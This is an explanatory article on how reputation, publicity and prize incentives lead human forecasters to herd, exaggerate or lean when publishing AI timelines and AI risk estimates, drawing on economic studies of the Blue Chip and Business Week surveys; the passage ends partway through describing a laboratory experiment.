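# How reputation and publicity bias public forecasts of AI risk and AI timelines

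## How a public forecast can differ from what the forecaster believes

Researchers, company executives and commentators regularly publish forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). Many give an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Others give a probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Officials, investors and laboratory heads plan around these forecasts, which change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, reports that the median forecast in a large survey of AI researchers for when machines will outperform humans at every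 task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

Publishing a forecast can bring the forecaster readers, clients, funding or ridicule. Economists have studied how these incentives affect forecasts of growth and company earnings, where outcomes are known quickly and records go back decades. Alfred Cowles documented the poor record of prominent stock pickers as early as 1933. In *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) conclude that checking forecasters' accuracy is not generally enough to keep them truthful, because they choose what to report partly to benefit themselves.

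### Three sources of error

A set of published forecasts can mislead because the forecasters are mistaken, because those who publish are not representative of everyone with a view, or because forecasters report something other than what they believe. Only the last of these is strategic. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), an essay on weather forecasting, makes part of this distinction by separating how well a forecast matches the forecaster's judgment from how well it matches the weather. A forecast's accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether it was sincere.

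Mistaken beliefs, selective publication and misreporting can all produce the same public forecasts. Suppose ten people publish dates for AGI, all close to 2030, and AGI on an agreed definition arrives in 2040. All ten may have extrapolated a fast trend and believed the result. Or a hundred people may have held views scattered evenly around 2040, and only the ten with the earliest dates thought them worth an essay. Or all ten may have privately expected 2040 and written 2030 because early dates attract readers. The remedy depends on the cause. Better evidence helps with mistaken beliefs, a survey of all hundred helps with selection, and misreporting calls for a change in forecasters' incentives.

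Rewards can also bias forecasts by affecting who makes them, even when everyone reports what they believe. An employer who promotes optimists will end up with forecasts that are sincere but optimistic.

### Prior, signal and honest forecast

Marinovic and colleagues start from two kinds of information. The prior is what everyone already knows, and the signal is what one forecaster knows in addition. The honest forecast is the date, number or probability that the forecaster believes, given both. In their model it is a weighted average:

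honest forecast = (v × prior + t × signal) / (v + t)

Here v is the precision of the prior and t the precision of the signal, so the more reliable source gets more weight.

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, are forecasting when AGI will arrive. Public evidence points to 2040, which is also the consensus, meaning the average or median of the forecasts already public. Ana has seen unpublished experiments that, taken alone, would point to 2030, while Ben has seen others that would point to 2050. If each considers the private evidence as reliable as the public evidence, Ana's honest forecast is 2035 and Ben's is 2045.

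Either of them might publish something else. Herding means reporting a forecast closer to the consensus than one's honest forecast. Exaggeration, which some economists call anti-herding, means reporting one further away. Partisan bias is a lean in one fixed direction because the forecaster or the employer gains from it. With every distortion set at three years, and the partisan one running towards early dates, the published dates would be these:

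| | Honest | Herding | Exaggeration | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2035 | 2038 | 2032 | 2032 |
| Ben | 2045 | 2042 | 2048 | 2042 |

Ana's forecast of 2032 could come from exaggeration or partisan bias, and Ben's forecast of 2042 from herding or partisan bias. Nobody can tell which from one forecaster alone. The average of the two forecasts distinguishes partisan bias from the other two, because herding and exaggeration leave it at 2040 while partisan bias moves it to 2037.

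A forecaster who wants to look well informed has a reason to stay near the consensus. But a winner-take-all contest, which rewards only the most accurate forecaster, gives entrants a reason to move away from it, because a correct forecast is more likely to win if few others made it.

For AI, an upward lean means an earlier date or a higher probability of harm, and a downward lean means a later date or a lower probability. A forecaster can lean upward on dates and downward on harm. For example, a company raising money might gain from forecasting an early date for AGI and a low probability of disaster.

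Confusing a forecaster's modal year with their median year can also look like bias. The modal year is the single most likely year, while the median is the year by which the forecaster gives even odds. Someone may think 2028 is the most likely year for AGI but give even odds only by 2033, because the remaining probability is spread over decades. If a newspaper prints "2028", the forecaster's timeline sounds five years shorter than their median, even though they misreported nothing.

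### Paying for an honest probability

A partial remedy for misreporting is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when only the honest report achieves that score. The most familiar example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses a logarithmic score.

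Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. The expected score weights the two possible scores by 0.3 and 0.7:

| Report | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

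Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome changes which report is best. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists the unsquared gap as another possible penalty. Under that rule, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting zero, so the best strategy would be to claim the event was impossible.

Even a proper scoring rule only weakly discourages small distortions. A forecaster who believes 30% but reports 20% worsens their expected Brier score by just 0.01, and may accept that if they gain much from sounding calm or alarmed. The incentive to report honestly also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. It can fail when a site turns scores into rankings, or when a question takes decades to settle.

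### Finding bias without seeing beliefs

Nobody can directly observe whether a forecast is honest, but economists can compare a long series of reported forecasts with the outcomes. An honest forecaster's errors should have no pattern that the forecaster could have predicted. For example, if someone's high forecasts usually turn out too high, that person should have lowered them.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, turned this into a test that economists still use. They fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast:

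outcome = a + b × forecast

If errors are zero on average and unrelated to the forecast, a is 0 and the slope b is 1. Distortion can change the slope. Ana's and Ben's honest beliefs put the expected outcomes ten years apart. If they exaggerate, their reports are sixteen years apart, so over many such cases the slope would be 10/16, or about 0.6. If they herd, their reports are only four years apart, and the slope would be 2.5. Partisan bias leaves the slope at 1 but produces an average error of three years.

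Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the test to American business forecasts, mostly from 1953 to 1963. The slopes were consistently below 1, though usually close to it, and the larger fault was that forecasters underestimated national output and consumption. Each series covered ten or eleven years. In samples that small, even a perfect forecaster's slope will differ from 1 by chance, so Mincer and Zarnowitz insisted on tests of statistical significance.

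A related test uses only the direction of the error. As Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann explain in a study of housing forecasts, an unbiased private forecast should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. If well over half of the forecasts above the consensus are too high, and well over half of those below it are too low, the forecasters are exaggerating their differences from the consensus. The reverse pattern points to herding.

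Probability forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States over 14 months. The Weather Channel made 4,930 same-day forecasts of a 20% chance of rain, and it rained after only 5.5% of them. If those forecasts had been calibrated, the share followed by rain would very rarely have fallen outside the range of about 18.5% to 21.5%.

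Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias may have come from the software the channel used. Its forecasters changed the verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software then adjusted the probability. Another possible explanation is that the forecasters wanted to please viewers, few of whom complain about carrying an umbrella they did not need.

In general, these tests can show that reports did not make the best use of the available information, but not why. Marinovic and colleagues concede that overconfidence would produce the same data as exaggeration, because a forecaster who overrates a private signal will sincerely stray too far from the consensus. Underconfidence likewise looks like herding. If forecasters start from different priors because they trust different models of the economy, their reports will spread out, and an economist who assumes a common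 prior may mistake that spread for exaggeration.

Whether forecasters appear to herd also depends on the test. *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, applied several tests to forecasts of nine currencies covering up to three decades. One test, based on how forecasters revise their numbers relative to the current consensus, suggested herding in 86% of cases. The share fell to 44% when the test used the previous consensus instead. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and leaned towards anti-herding in the rest. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that the forecasters mostly just disagreed, and that their forecasts contained a good deal of noise.

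An average of honest forecasts can stay too close to the public view even when nobody herds. Suppose the true date is 2030, the public figure is 2040, and a hundred forecasters like Ana each have independent private evidence. Their signals scatter around 2030, but each forecaster sensibly gives half the weight to the public figure, so their honest forecasts average 2035. Someone who could pool all the private evidence would forecast a date close to 2030. A consensus that fails the test is therefore no evidence that its members were dishonest.

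### Why AI forecasts resist these tests

All of this depends on having outcomes to check forecasts against, and the most important claims about AI have hardly any. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet resolved, so no forecaster has a record on that question. Older predictions were mostly informal guesses about loosely described targets. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions, which found no visible difference between expert predictions, non-expert predictions and predictions that had already failed.

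Adding more forecasters would not make bias in AGI forecasts easier to detect. If a thousand people forecast the year of AGI, there will still be only one outcome, and anything that changes it will shift all their errors in the same direction. If a war cut off the supply of advanced chips and delayed AGI by five years, a thousand honest forecasts would all look too early, just as if partisan bias had produced them. In their study of The Weather Channel's rain forecasts, Bickel and Kim ignored any forecast value used fewer than 40 times at a given lead time. By their formula, even with ten unrelated events, each forecast at 20%, any observed frequency from zero to above 50% would be consistent with the forecasts, so almost no forecaster could fail the test.

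Short-range questions resolve, and some forecasters have good records on them, but it is uncertain whether that skill carries over to long-range questions. Predicting next year's score on a test of AI ability is a different task from predicting an unprecedented change decades away, and Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration on near questions does not guarantee calibration on far ones. A forecaster who names 2050 is also unlikely to be penalized for being wrong, because they can get attention now and will probably have retired before the error shows.

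Forecasts also depend on how the predicted event is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though many readers would take the two targets for the same thing. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, since a capability can exist in a laboratory long before firms reorganise around it. A forecaster who defines the target loosely can also, once the predicted date has passed, claim success under an easier definition or more time under a harder one.

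Forecasts can also change what they describe. Forecasts of an early date draw money and talent into AI and may make the event happen sooner. Loud warnings may prompt precautions that prevent the harm, and the people who gave the warnings will then look like alarmists. The economists' tests assume that the forecast did not affect the outcome, which is reasonable for rain but doubtful for AI.

Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 30% and knows that a Brier score will count only if people survive to compute it. For an ordinary event, the forecaster would expect the best score from reporting 30%. Here the best report is zero, because the score counts only if extinction hasn't happened. Reciprocal scoring is one attempt to get around this problem. It scores forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts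 of another skilled group, so nobody has to wait for the event.

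## Economists forecasting for publicity in the Blue Chip survey

*Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly American newsletter, compiles several dozen professional forecasts of the economy and prints their average. In the 1990s its publisher held an annual dinner for the most accurate forecaster of the previous year and named the winner in later issues. Winning could help a career. When Laurence Meyer was nominated in 1996 to the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, newspapers pointed out that his firm had twice produced the survey's best forecast.

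The Blue Chip consensus is public and more accurate than almost any single forecaster, so a firm that cared only about accuracy could copy it. Many firms instead publish forecasts well away from it, year after year. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) explains this as a pursuit of publicity.

### Pay for accuracy and pay for publicity

The model has two kinds of client. Intensive users of forecasts track each forecaster's accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best in the previous period. Employers therefore reward forecasters both for small errors and for the publicity of having been right:

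expected pay = base pay − s × (forecast − mean)² + b × P × f / n

The mean is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. P is the value of the publicity, f is the probability that the forecast turns out right, and n is the number of forecasters who published it and would share the publicity. The weights s and b reflect how much the employer cares about accuracy and publicity, respectively.

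All forecasters in the model know the same probabilities and can see one another's forecasts. Laster and colleagues accept that real forecasters disagree, but they wanted to know whether forecasts would spread out even if everyone held the same beliefs. The assumption that forecasters can see their rivals' forecasts is more realistic, because economists publish reports, speak to the press and talk to each other.

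### Why identical forecasters spread out

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that next year's growth has a 50% chance of being 3%, a 30% chance of being 5% and a 20% chance of being 0%. The mean is 3%, so if employers paid only for accuracy, all 100 would publish 3%.

Now suppose that employers pay only for publicity, which is worth $100,000 in total, and that everyone who names the right figure gets an equal share. If all 100 published 3%, each would have a 50% chance of receiving $1,000, for an expected $500. A forecaster who switched to 0% would have a 20% chance of keeping the whole $100,000, for an expected $20,000. Others would switch too, until nobody could gain by moving. That happens when 50 forecast 3%, 30 forecast 5% and 20 forecast 0%:

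| Forecast | Probability | Forecasters | Share if right | Expected pay | Expected pay for one more who switches to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 50 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $980 |
| 5% | 30% | 30 | $3,333 | $1,000 | $968 |
| 0% | 20% | 20 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $952 |

Everyone expects $1,000, and anyone who switched would expect less, because one more person would share the prize. The same reasoning works for any set of probabilities. If some outcome had too few forecasters for its probability, it would pay better than the others, and forecasters would move to it until the difference disappeared.

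All 100 economists hold identical beliefs, although a newspaper reader who saw these forecasts might conclude that they had split into three camps. The spread of the forecasts reflects only how uncertain growth is. Half of the economists have published something other than their honest forecast, but the published forecasts still average 3%.

The largest individual rewards go to forecasters who correctly predict an unlikely outcome. In the model they have no special skill, so occasional clients learn nothing by following them, and real clients may do even worse. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied three years of forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*, and according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had been right when they went against the crowd were the worst forecasters over the longer run. One of them, Sung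 Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

When employers also care about accuracy, forecasts move back towards the mean. Suppose each forecaster in the example also pays a fine of $200 times the square of their error in percentage points. The expected fine is then $800 higher for forecasting 5% than for forecasting 3%, and $1,800 higher for forecasting 0%. The forecasters settle with 72 at 3%, 20 at 5% and 8 at 0%. Their average forecast rises to 3.16%, slightly above the true mean, because the fine discourages forecasts of 0% more than forecasts of 5%. Laster and colleagues prove that the consensus is unbiased when the probabilities are symmetrical around the mean, which they aren't here.

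If employers differ in how much they value publicity, forecasters whose employers value it most will make the forecasts furthest from the mean, and those paid mainly for accuracy will stay near it. Laster and colleagues could test this prediction without knowing what any forecaster believed.

The original model allows a fractional number of forecasters at each value, which is a good approximation only for large groups. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that a stable arrangement always exists even for fairly small groups, as long as the number of forecasters is at least 2 divided by the probability of the least likely outcome. In the growth example, the minimum is ten people, who would split five, three and two.

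Frongillo and colleagues also apply this reasoning to contests over yes-or-no events in which only the entrant with the best Brier score wins. With enough entrants who share the same information, everyone reports either 0% or 100%. If an event has a 30% chance, about 30% of the entrants will report 100% and the rest will report 0%. The single prize therefore removes the Brier score's incentive to report honestly.

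### The Blue Chip forecasts, 1976 to 1995

Laster and colleagues tested the model on forecasts of the following year's real growth in American national output, taken from the newsletter's December issues from 1976 to 1995. The data contained 1,197 forecasts from 129 firms. They sorted the firms into six types with help from the newsletter's editor.

They predicted the order in advance. Industrial corporations use forecasts mainly for their own planning, so they should stay closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, such as consultants and advisory services, need media attention to find clients and should stray furthest. Banks, securities firms and companies that sell econometric models should fall in between. To measure deviation, Laster and colleagues took the gap between each forecast and the consensus, ignored its sign, and averaged the gaps for each type of employer:

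| Employer | Firms | Average gap from consensus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasters | 38 | 0.82 |
| Securities firms | 14 | 0.52 |
| Other | 17 | 0.45 |
| Econometric modellers | 12 | 0.43 |
| Banks | 30 | 0.41 |
| Industrial corporations | 18 | 0.37 |

The order matched the prediction, and independent forecasters strayed more than twice as far as industrial corporations did. But the type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in these gaps.

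Laster and colleagues also looked for partisan bias by averaging the gaps between forecasts and the consensus with their signs kept, so that high and low forecasts could cancel out. On average, five of the six types of forecaster differed from the consensus by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The exception was the mixed "other" group, where financial publications accounted for the difference. Independent forecasters as a group therefore strayed in both directions, as the publicity model predicts.

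Laster and colleagues compared the consensus with the 38 firms that had at least twelve forecasts they could check against the first official growth figures. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one firm. Its root-mean-square error was 22% smaller than the average forecaster's. Four firms beat the consensus in the first decade and ten in the second, but none did so in both.

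Some of the consensus's advantage is automatic. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, set out the identity behind it:

squared error of the consensus = average squared error of the forecasters − variance of their forecasts

Whenever forecasts differ, the consensus has a smaller squared error than the forecasters do on average, whatever their motives. If growth is 2% and two forecasters predict 1% and 5%, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The consensus of 3% has a squared error of only 1, and the difference of 4 is the variance of the forecasts. The consensus won't automatically beat 37 of 38 firms, but it could do so if the forecasters were honest and their errors partly cancelled out. The differences between employers are better evidence of strategic forecasting.

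### Other reasons why employers might differ

People who hold unusual views with great confidence may be more likely to become independent forecasters, so their unusual forecasts may be sincere. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, provide some evidence on this from a *Wall Street Journal* survey that prints each economist's name and employer. Economists whose firms bore their own names strayed further from the average than others did, by an extra 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points on interest rates. But once Mitchell and Pearce allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant. Economists only occasionally moved between types of employer, so the survey can't separate the effect of the job from the character of the person who chose it.

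Overconfidence could also explain forecasts that stray too far from the consensus. Laster and colleagues discuss Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann's study of Treasury bill forecasts, in which raising a forecast by 10 hundredths of a percentage point relative to the previous month's consensus added 5.6 to 7.9 hundredths to the error. Ehrbeck and Waldmann thought the forecasters were overconfident, while Laster and colleagues argue that they were seeking publicity. Overconfidence may matter more for distant events. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes the economist Marco Del Negro's analysis of professional forecasts from 1982 to 2022, in which forecasters were underconfident over periods of less than a year.

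Independent forecasters had the largest errors in the Blue Chip data, which suggests that they didn't stray from the consensus because they had better information. Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, argues that any test of the publicity model should check accuracy as well as distance from the consensus, and checks both for 53 Japanese institutions over 26 years. Research institutions, which gain most from publicity in Japan, made the most extreme forecasts of the following year's growth. Trading companies, which use forecasts internally, stayed closest to the consensus and were the most accurate. The research institutions had the largest errors, but not by a statistically significant margin. Ashiya considers the results good support for the publicity model. They are evidence against the explanation that research institutions had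 better information, but overconfidence could also make forecasts extreme and inaccurate.

Forecasters may get publicity for extreme views even when they turn out wrong. Laster and colleagues call this the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card index in which journalists kept their contacts. A journalist who wants a pessimist for an article will call someone known for pessimism, whatever that person's record. If so, the same forecasters should be consistently high or consistently low, whereas the main model makes no prediction about consistency. Ferderer and Freedman cite a 1990 study by Roy Batchelor and Pami Dua, which found that individual Blue Chip members stayed persistently above or below the consensus. That pattern fits the Rolodex hypothesis, although a lasting difference of opinion would also produce it.

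The pattern among employers may not have lasted, since Ferderer and Freedman report that Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng could not reproduce it with more recent data. The variance of Blue Chip growth forecasts fell by more than 70% between 1977 and 2011. Over the same period, the survey's accuracy award lost much of its value because its $5,000 prize never rose with inflation and the media paid less attention to winners. Under the publicity model, weaker rewards for winning should bring forecasts closer together. But forecasters also began sharing computer models, and economists came to agree more about theory, so the award's decline may explain little of the fall in variance.

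### AI commentators who live on attention

Applied to AI, the model predicts that the commentators who depend most on attention will publish the forecast dates furthest from the consensus, some early and some late. People who forecast for a company's internal planning would stay near the consensus. Published dates would vary widely even if everyone privately agreed on the probabilities.

The average published date would be about right if those probabilities were symmetrical. They probably aren't for AGI, which can't arrive much earlier than now but could be many decades away. Forecasters who cared somewhat about accuracy would avoid the most distant dates, just as the fine in the growth example discouraged forecasts of 0%. The average published date would then tend to be too early, even though nobody preferred early dates.

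These predictions assume that publicity goes only to forecasters who turn out to be right. Official growth figures come out every January, but no official figure will show next year who was right about AGI. Commentators get attention when they publish, as the scenario *AI 2027* did years before anyone could check its main predictions. The Rolodex hypothesis therefore fits AGI forecasts better than the main model does, and under it the number of people who name a date no longer depends on how probable that date is. Suppose all commentators give AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, but essays predicting it get 70% of readers' attention. If commentators care only about attention, and those who make the same prediction share it equally, 70 out of 100 will predict AGI by 2030. The average forecast would then be biased towards whatever readers find most interesting.

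AI commentators also have fewer clients who track their accuracy, so they risk less by making extreme forecasts. The main model can't explain public warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to award a prize for accuracy if they came true. People who give such warnings must have another reason, such as sincere belief, a wish to prompt precautions, or the attention they receive now.

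The assumption of shared beliefs is also doubtful for AI, where people disagree about both what AGI means and when it will arrive. Laster and colleagues expect forecasters to exaggerate less when they disagree, because their honest forecasts already differ. A commentator who sincerely expects AGI unusually early or late can attract attention by saying so. Attention would then distort the debate mainly by making unusual forecasts more visible, rather than by leading people to misreport their beliefs.

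## Reputation and prizes in the Business Week growth forecasts

Laster and colleagues assumed that all forecasters know the same things, so their publicity model can't show what forecasters do with private evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, give each forecaster private evidence and compare two motives. Forecasters who want to look well informed shift their forecasts towards what everyone already believes, while those competing for a single prize shift theirs away from it. With Iván Marinovic, they later estimated which motive was stronger among economists whom the American magazine *Business Week* surveyed at the end of each year.

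Ana's honest forecast of 2035 lies halfway between the date suggested by the public evidence (2040) and the date suggested by her unpublished experiments (2030). Suppose each source has a standard deviation of ten years, so it falls within ten years of the true date about two-thirds of the time.

### Impressing an audience that expects honesty

Suppose Ana's career depends on whether future employers think she has good private information. They can't see her experiments, but they know the public evidence pointed to 2040. If she forecasts 2035 and they assume she reports honestly, they can infer that her private evidence pointed to 2030. When AGI arrives, they will compare the actual date with 2030, and the closer the two are, the better informed they will think she was.

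Ana expects AGI in 2035, so she expects her experiments to look five years too early. She would impress employers more if they believed her experiments had pointed to 2035, and to make them believe this she has to publish 2037.5, halfway between 2035 and 2040. This reduces the squared error she expects employers to find in her private evidence from 75 to 50.

If the honest weight on the signal is w, the report that most impresses a trusting audience gives the signal a weight of w². Ana's honest weight is 1/2, so the report that most impresses such an audience gives her experiments a weight of only 1/4.

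The incentive arises because employers try to judge the information behind Ana's forecast. If they measured only the gap between her forecast and the outcome, she would do best by publishing 2035. The incentive also disappears if there is no public evidence, because her best guess would then rest on her experiments alone. These are special cases. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) proves that experts who want to look well informed will report everything they know only under unusually balanced conditions. In its main examples, experts lean towards what people already expect, because an extreme prediction is too likely to look badly informed.

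Marinovic and colleagues point out that forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat the public estimate if the outcome never became known. Expecting their forecasts to be checked against the outcome gives forecasters some reason to use their own evidence, but for AGI that check may be decades away.

### An audience that sees through the shading

Suppose employers understand Ana's incentives and work out that a forecast of 2037.5 means she has private evidence of 2030. To make them infer private evidence of 2035, she now has to publish 2038.75. If they adjust again, she moves to about 2039.4. Each adjustment halves the remaining distance to 2040, and if everyone published 2040, the forecasts would contain no private information.

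Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters can still communicate some of their information. In one stable arrangement, they say only whether their evidence points to an earlier or a later date than the public estimate. Ana says "earlier", and so does someone whose experiments point to 2039. Employers can't tell the two apart, so they treat "earlier" as a forecast of about 2034.4 and "later" as a forecast of about 2045.6. Ana has no reason to lie, because she thinks AGI is more likely to come before 2040 than after.

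These reports don't lean towards the consensus, but they are coarse, so employers' estimates are less precise. With public evidence alone, the expected squared error of their best estimate is 100. An honest forecast from Ana would reduce it to 50, while "earlier" or "later" reduces it only to 68. People therefore forecast worse when they want to be seen as good forecasters. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention an article in *The Economist* about a group of London dustmen who had forecast the economy surprisingly well and presumably had no reputation to protect.

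A researcher who says only that AGI will arrive "sooner than most people think" is making this kind of report. The researcher may be sincere and still leave out most of what they know.

### Competing for a single prize

Some forecasters care more about their rank than about general esteem. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, typically published an article about the economist who did best in its half-yearly survey. Ottaviani and Sørensen model a contest with very many entrants, in which those who name the right value share the prize. As in the publicity model, a forecaster's expected reward is the chance of being right divided by the number of others who would also be right.

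Suppose all of Ana's rivals report honestly. They each give half the weight to 2040, so many of them will be right if AGI arrives in 2040 and few will be right if it arrives in 2030. Ana thinks 2035 is the most likely year, but years close to it are almost as likely. By moving a little further from 2040, she gives up very little chance of being right and faces noticeably fewer winners. The table sets each quantity to 100 for a forecast of 2035:

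| Ana's forecast | Chance of being right | Rivals who would also be right | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2033 | 96 | 89 | 108 |
| 2030 | 78 | 69 | 113 |
| 2028 | 61 | 55 | 111 |

Against honest rivals, Ana should publish 2030 and ignore the public evidence. But her rivals can reason in the same way. If they all based their forecasts only on their private evidence, those forecasts would centre on the true date. The same number of rivals would then win whichever year proved correct, so Ana's best forecast would be 2035 again.

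The contest settles between these extremes. If v is the precision of the public evidence and t the precision of the signal, the stable weight c on the signal satisfies:

v × c² = t × (1 − c)

When the two precisions are equal, c is 0.618, so Ana publishes about 2033.8.

This exaggeration makes each forecast slightly worse but improves the average. Ana's expected squared error rises from 50 to about 53. The average of very many honest forecasts would have an expected squared error of 25, because everyone gives a lot of weight to the same public evidence. In the contest, forecasters give that evidence less weight, and the expected squared error of the average falls to about 15. A reader who knows the contest weight can also work back from the exaggerated 2033.8 to private evidence of 2030 and an honest forecast of 2035, which would be impossible with a report of only "earlier".

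### Forecasters who want both

Most forecasters probably care about both their reputation and their rank. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model, where μ is the public estimate and s is the private signal:

forecast = (1 − α)μ + αs

The weight α depends on θ, which measures how much reputation matters relative to the prize. It is the positive solution of this equation:

vα² + tα = t − 2θv / (t + v)

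When θ is zero, only the prize matters and α is the contest weight. As θ rises, α falls, until it reaches zero and forecasters can give only coarse reports. For Ana, the results are:

| θ, as a share of the level at which α reaches zero | α | Ana's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.618 | 2033.8 |
| 25% | 0.500 | 2035.0 |
| 50% | 0.366 | 2036.3 |
| 75% | 0.207 | 2037.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 2040.0 |

In this model, forecasters can consistently shade their forecasts towards the public estimate even though the audience understands what they are doing. They don't go all the way to the public estimate, because that would reduce their chance of winning the prize too much.

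Forecasts are honest only when θ equals tv / 2(t + v), because the two distortions then cancel out. Nothing in the model moves forecasters towards this value. The value also depends on how precise the evidence is, so career incentives that happen to produce honest forecasts of next year's growth could still distort forecasts of AGI.

### What the Business Week forecasts show

Marinovic and colleagues estimated the model from 1,318 forecasts of annual growth in American national output between 1972 and 2004, a period in which the survey grew from about 20 forecasters to more than 60. They used the variance of growth, the variance of the forecasts and the covariance between the two to calculate the precision of the public and private information and the weight that forecasters gave to their signals.

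The errors in the forecasters' private signals had about 6.5 times the variance of growth itself, so an honest forecaster would have given the signals a weight of 0.13. Forecasters actually gave them about 0.27. For signals of this quality, the formula for a pure contest gives a weight of about 0.32, and Marinovic and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that forecasters cared only about the contest.

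This result is closely related to Mincer and Zarnowitz's test. In the model, the slope of their line equals the honest weight divided by the actual weight, so it is about 0.5. Exaggeration would produce a slope below 1.

The 1,318 forecasts cover only 33 outcomes, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,318 independent forecasts would. Marinovic and colleagues report that the gap between 0.27 and 0.13 is statistically significant at the 1% level, but note that the test assumes independent observations.

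The model also assumes that the public estimate was the same every year. Under that assumption, the model's estimates imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points among forecasts made in the same year, but the actual figure averaged 0.84. Forecasters moved up and down together much more than the model predicts, presumably because they responded to the same news. Some of what looks like too much weight on private signals may therefore be a shared overreaction to public information.

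The average forecast was also too low, at 2.7% against actual growth of 3.2%, and neither motive in the model would bias forecasts in one direction. Marinovic and colleagues had no data on what any forecaster stood to win, and inferred the influence of a contest from the forecasts themselves.

### Older and bolder forecasters

Researchers can also look for strategic behaviour by comparing forecasters whose incentives should differ. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), Lamont found that as economists became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and significantly less accurate. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, he used two decades of the *Business Week* survey and had worked for a forecasting firm for two years. He told the magazine that forecasters are paid for their reputation.

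In her example, Ana knew no more about her ability than her audience did. That may be realistic for newcomers, who would then be expected to stay close to the consensus. Established forecasters have had time to learn how good they are. Skilled forecasters rightly trust their own evidence more, so their honest forecasts tend to lie further from the consensus, and an extreme forecast can advertise skill. Concern for reputation can therefore lead experienced forecasters to exaggerate even without a contest.

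The falling accuracy is evidence against the idea that older economists strayed from the consensus because they had better information. But the cause may not have been reputation, since they may have become overconfident or kept using models that no longer worked. Age is also a weak test of the theory, because Marinovic and colleagues describe a rival model of reputation, by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, which predicts that young people will be bold and older people cautious. Lamont's result may not hold outside *Business Week* either, because *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicts it using an anonymous survey.

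### A laboratory test with coloured balls

In a laboratory, researchers can see the forecaster's private signal, so they don't have to infer misreporting from errors. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) used balls with a coloured shell, which represented the forecaster's private signal, and a hidden coloured core, which represented the outcome. A computer drew each ball from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, shell and core always matched. In the uninformative urn, half the shells were blue and half were orange, whatever the colour of the core.

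One participant, the reporter, learned the colour of the ball's shell and sent a report about it. Another, the evaluator, saw the report and the ball's core, then estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, so they wanted to look well informed. Evaluators were paid for accuracy. To keep the game simple, reporters who saw a blue shell had to say so, while those who saw an orange shell could report either colour.

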